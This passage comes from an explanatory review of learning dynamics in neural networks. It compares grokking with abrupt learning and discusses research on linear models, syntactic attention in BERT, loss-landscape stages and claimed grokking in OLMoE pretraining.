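| 2,000 | about 720 | about 1,200 |
| 1,111 | about 2,400 | about 23,000 |

As the threshold becomes stricter, the delay approaches

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²),

where r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. The delay is longest when r is close to 1. With fewer examples than inputs, the training examples give no information about some directions, and without weight decay the test loss never falls to zero.

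With unlimited data, ν is 1 in every direction, so the two losses are identical and fall from the first step without a plateau. The model therefore groks on limited data without regularisation, even though it learns smoothly on fresh data. If grokking means any long delay between training accuracy and test accuracy, this contradicts the claim that grokking always combines a phase transition with limited data and regularisation.

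The linear model doesn't contradict the narrower claim of Nanda and colleagues, because they describe grokking as beginning with a test loss that gets worse, and the linear model's test loss only improves. Levi and colleagues call the jump an artefact of how they define accuracy and say that nothing changes in the model at that point. The counterexample is most useful as a warning that a late jump in test accuracy doesn't prove that the model has found a new method.

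Other work has found the same delay in simple models. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. It also describes how adding irrelevant inputs to the data lengthens the delay. This would have the same effect in the linear model because r would rise. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a model that groks without regularisation, limits on numerical precision or spikes in the loss.

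### Runs that would classify an unclear curve

Abrupt learning, grokking on a rule that is hard to find, or the slow fitting seen in linear models could each make test accuracy stay flat for a long time and then jump. The table lists the results to expect from further measurements and runs in each case.

| Check | Abrupt learning | Grokking on a hard-to-find rule | Slow fitting, as in the linear model |
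|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on training examples and on new ones during the flat stretch | Both high and nearly equal | Low on training examples, high on new ones | Lower on training examples, but both fall steadily |
| Same model with new training examples at every step | The curve stays much the same | The gap disappears, and a shared plateau and drop remain | The gap and the delay both disappear |
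| Same training data without weight decay | The plateau remains and may be shorter | The delay is usually longer, and the model may never generalise | The delay remains if there are enough examples |

The first check takes the least compute because it needs no new training run if the researcher has saved copies of the model. But the new examples must differ from the training data in every way that matters. In the Markov-chain experiments, the train-test gap appeared only on new chains, so testing on new sequences from the training chains would have missed it. The researcher should also plot the loss, since accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly.

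The second check should keep the batch size and the number of steps the same, so that only the amount of repetition changes. A few training sets of intermediate size would also help. As the training set grows, the delay in grokking should shrink, whereas the sudden drop in abrupt learning should persist.

Removing weight decay is the least reliable way to tell the cases apart, because some models grok without it and others don't. It can still show whether weight decay drives a particular delay. If the model doesn't generalise, the researcher should train it for much longer, and compute the loss in 64-bit arithmetic to rule out rounding errors, before concluding that it never will.

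## Which of the two occurs when language models are pretrained

Most language models are pretrained with about one pass through a very large collection of text, so pretraining resembles online training, where a gap between training and test performance has little chance to open. The sudden changes seen during pretraining are therefore closer to abrupt learning than to grokking. Two recent papers still report something like grokking, but they define it differently from Power and colleagues.

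### Reading the text once

When every text appears only once, as in online training, the training loss measures how well the model predicts new text. Grokking requires the model to keep training on examples it has already solved, which it can't do in a single pass.

Pretraining stops resembling online training when text repeats. Web collections contain copied pages and popular quotations, and short phrases recur even when whole pages do not. Developers also deliberately repeat scarce kinds of text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a paper on reusing training data, notes that the developers of the SmolLM2 language models saw an early plateau when they repeated mathematics data for around ten epochs. It adds that beyond a certain number of repetitions, models tend to memorise their training data and generalise less well.

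A train-test gap can open on the repeated part of the data, so grokking is possible there in principle, but this gap would barely affect the average loss. If repeated mathematics made up 2% of the tokens, and the model's loss on it were 1.0 lower than on new mathematics, the training loss would be only 0.02 lower than the loss on a fresh sample of the same mixture.

### Many sudden drops in one smooth curve

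A smooth average loss can also hide abrupt learning. Suppose a model has to learn 100 separate skills, each of which matters for 1% of the tokens. The loss on a skill's tokens is 6 until the model learns that skill, then falls to 2 within a few steps. Starting from step 1,000, the model learns ten skills each time the training time doubles.

| Step | Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 6.0 |
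| 2,000 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 32,000 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 1,024,000 | 100 | 2.0 |

Suppose a model learns 100 skills at different times, and each skill lowers the loss from 6 to 2 on a separate 1% of tokens. Each skill then lowers the average loss by only 0.04, which ordinary variation between batches could hide. The plotted curve falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, with no visible jumps. If the model learned all 100 skills together, the average loss would drop from 6 to 2 at once. A single skill that affected 10% of tokens would lower the average by 0.4, enough to show as a bump like the one Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads formed.

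A smooth average loss is compatible with sudden changes in individual skills, but a hundred skills that each improved gradually could produce the same curve. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the skills separately, as Baherwani and colleagues did when they found jumps in Pythia models.

### Attention that follows grammar in BERT

In one case, the average loss on ordinary text does drop suddenly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained a 12-layer BERT on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three random seeds. During training, 15% of the tokens were hidden, and BERT learned to predict them from the words on both sides.

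Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to the noun it describes, and another might link "nests" to the verb. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they found the best head for each type of relation and computed how often these heads attended most to the correct word.

They also tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and the other breaks a rule, such as "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

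In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. As the fall began, the measure of syntactic attention spiked and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP then rose abruptly as the loss kept falling. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and when they plotted progress against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. Neither pass-or-fail scoring nor a burst of larger steps therefore caused the jumps.

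This drop is closer to abrupt learning than to grokking. It occurred in the loss on held-out text, and by step 30,000 the model had trained on at most 3.9 billion tokens, or roughly one pass through the two collections. The drop was therefore not delayed generalisation from examples the model had already fitted.

To test whether syntactic attention caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

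L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j).

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives the pair, counting both directions. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
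| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared and the model remained worse at grammar. It still scored above chance, so it learned some grammar by other means. Encouraging syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later, with little change in BLiMP. Syntactic attention therefore seems necessary for the jump in grammar, but more of it doesn't make a better model. Across 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained with different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention did not predict either the loss or the BLiMP score.

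Using a penalty to suppress syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. This also gave the model a slight advantage in loss, which had disappeared by step 300,000. With longer suppression, the later spike in syntactic attention became weaker and eventually did not occur.

When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty in place, the loss began to drop at about step 6,000, well before the drop in ordinary training. They suggest that the model was learning to use more distant context, which syntactic attention would otherwise have crowded out. The models performed worst when the researchers removed the penalty during this early drop.

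The penalty may have suppressed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. The suppressed model did put less weight on each word's nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be a structure closely associated with syntactic attention instead of syntactic attention itself.

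The suppressed model also improved in sudden jumps while its loss on held-out text fell smoothly. It became better at predicting a hidden word from long stretches of text first, then from progressively shorter ones, with a separate jump for each length. In ordinary BERT, the jumps for all lengths seemed to happen together, although the saved checkpoints may have been too infrequent to separate them. Chen and colleagues caution that such jumps might disappear with a better architecture and optimiser settings.

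### Stages found from the shape of the loss

Chen and colleagues had to decide in advance which ability to measure. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for stages of training without choosing an ability first. It uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

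Take a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient and c is a constant. The full formula can include a logarithmic factor. A model with two weights and the loss u² + v² has a single best setting, and λ is 1. In the earlier example of two multiplied weights, every setting with uv = 1 has zero loss. The weights can slide along that curve for free, so λ is only ½. A lower coefficient means more freedom, and researchers also read it as a simpler model.

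A network has too many weights to compute this volume directly. Hoogland and colleagues moved the weights randomly near a saved checkpoint, with a pull towards low loss, and measured how far the average loss rose above the checkpoint's loss. They multiplied this increase by a constant that depends on the number of samples and the amount of noise. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, but they report stable estimates throughout training.

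The researchers studied a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no feed-forward layers, trained on varied text. They marked a boundary wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off, so these plateaus are in the coefficient, not the loss.

| Steps | Main change that Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
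| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

The previous-token heads and induction heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in the attention patterns or the outputs. The coefficient fell in the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler while building the circuit.

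Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on sequences of examples, with a new linear rule generating each sequence. It first ignored the examples and predicted values near zero, the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to infer the rule from the examples. In two later stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero.

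Hoogland and colleagues' method, which tracks the local learning coefficient, can find a change before anyone knows which circuit is responsible, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to work out the finished algorithm first. But the stages it finds coincide with changes in the models without explaining them, and Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal link to future work. They point out that studies of grokking also describe models becoming simpler. That resemblance isn't enough to call these stages grokking, because the method measures the coefficient rather than a gap between training and test performance.

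### A claim of grokking in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that grokking occurs in nearly single-pass pretraining. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights, whose developers published copies saved during training. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

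Li and colleagues used ten evenly spaced checkpoints. For each of mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry, they took 10,000 texts from the training data and 10,000 test questions.

- A text counts as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its average loss per token is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each kind of material, so that 20–25% of the texts counted as memorised before the end of training.
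- A test question counts as generalised from the checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly almost every time. Before testing each checkpoint, they briefly fine-tuned it on instructions so that it could follow the questions.

Li and colleagues grouped the texts by when OLMoE memorised them and the questions by when the model generalised, then matched groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they plot, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later, which they interpret as harder. Because different groups made the change at different times, they call this local grokking and say that OLMoE shows no single transition for all its data.

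The delay they report doesn't fit the usual meaning of grokking. In their robustness tests, the loss threshold for memorisation ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%, so a model at that level could not recite the text. In Power and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the model had solved nearly all its training examples before the delay began.

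Li and colleagues point out that in a single pass over the training data, the loss on a text can converge before the model has read it, and that earlier work might count this as generalisation. A text could therefore be classed as "memorised" because the model had already learned enough from other texts to predict it.

The grouping also produces much of the curves' shape. A text enters a group only if its loss stays nearly constant afterwards, so the group's loss must look flat. A question enters a group because the model starts answering it reliably at a certain checkpoint, so the group's accuracy must rise there. Li and colleagues also concentrated on texts memorised early, which leaves more time for the model to learn the matched questions later. The delay may still be real, but a flat loss followed by a rise in accuracy is weaker evidence for it here than it would be on a fixed training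 set and test set.

Even a real delay would have a simpler explanation: OLMoE keeps training on new text while its loss on one group of texts is flat, and the new text could teach it to answer the questions. In the modular-addition experiments, the model was given no new examples during the delay.

A second finding by Li and colleagues depends less on how "grokking" is defined. They recorded which experts each text used in each layer and compared these paths between texts. After the loss on a group of texts had flattened, the paths of texts in the same subject became more alike. Across the four subjects, the similarity between paths and the smoothness of each path from layer to layer both had absolute correlations above 0.92 with test accuracy.

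Those correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily over time will usually correlate. Paths for mathematics did not grow steadily more similar to paths for code, so the change was at least not a general drift across all text. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 55 million weights, tested without fine-tuning. The routing result shows that a model can keep changing internally after its loss on some texts has settled.

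### Phrases the model has and has not seen

In their reply, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) try to bring back the comparison between training examples and unseen ones. They object that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the delay in OLMoE comes from pretraining alone, and that Li and colleagues defined grokking from the training loss, with no validation split.

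Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a copy of each every 100 steps for 2,000 steps. They divided BLiMP's sentence pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. They treated the pairs whose phrases appeared as training examples and the rest as test examples.

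In the 60-million-weight models, accuracy reached 80% on the seen phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unseen ones, depending on the grammatical rule and the seed. Dividing the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes did not produce similar delays. The loss on the web text fell smoothly, while accuracy on different rules improved at different checkpoints, as in the invented example of 100 skills.

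Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets met the researchers' criteria. One of the six showed no delay, and the researchers dropped it from the main analysis, so the remaining five provide little evidence of how common the effect is.

Word frequency is a likely alternative explanation. Phrases that occur in a limited sample of web text tend to use common words, and a model learns common words early. The random groups control for size but not for word frequency. The split also counts a phrase as seen if it occurred at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model could have reached 80% on some pairs before it was trained on their phrases.

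Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking. They acknowledge that the unseen examples do not test unseen grammar, because the model may have seen the same rule in other phrases. The delay is also short, and the model had reached only 80% accuracy on the seen phrases when it began. A model that learns frequent cases first and rarer ones soon afterwards could produce the same curves without first relying on memorised answers.

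*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence against a long delay between memorisation and generalisation. It compared texts that language models had memorised with control texts. The loss on both flattened around step 5,000, about when BLiMP scores stopped improving. From this and from the internal components behind the loss, the paper suggests that the two develop in parallel. BLiMP covers only grammar, so a delay in another ability could still exist.

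### Evidence from larger models

Sudden learning of individual skills has the stronger support, but most of the experiments that test its cause, such as those on BERT and Pythia, used models far smaller than OLMoE. In models with billions of weights, researchers have watched induction heads form within a short period of training but have not altered that training to test what the heads contribute. The evidence that large models learn many other skills suddenly still comes mostly from smaller models.

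The OLMoE study's evidence for grokking is the order of events in a large model, and we can only infer from that order that the model switched from memorising to generalising. Data that developers repeat on purpose would allow a better test. Researchers could train a model on the same mathematics texts for many epochs and hold back other texts from the same source. If the model grokked, its loss on the repeated texts would become very low long before its loss on the held-back texts fell. A second run on the same data without the repeated mathematics would show whether training on the other data alone produced the improvement.
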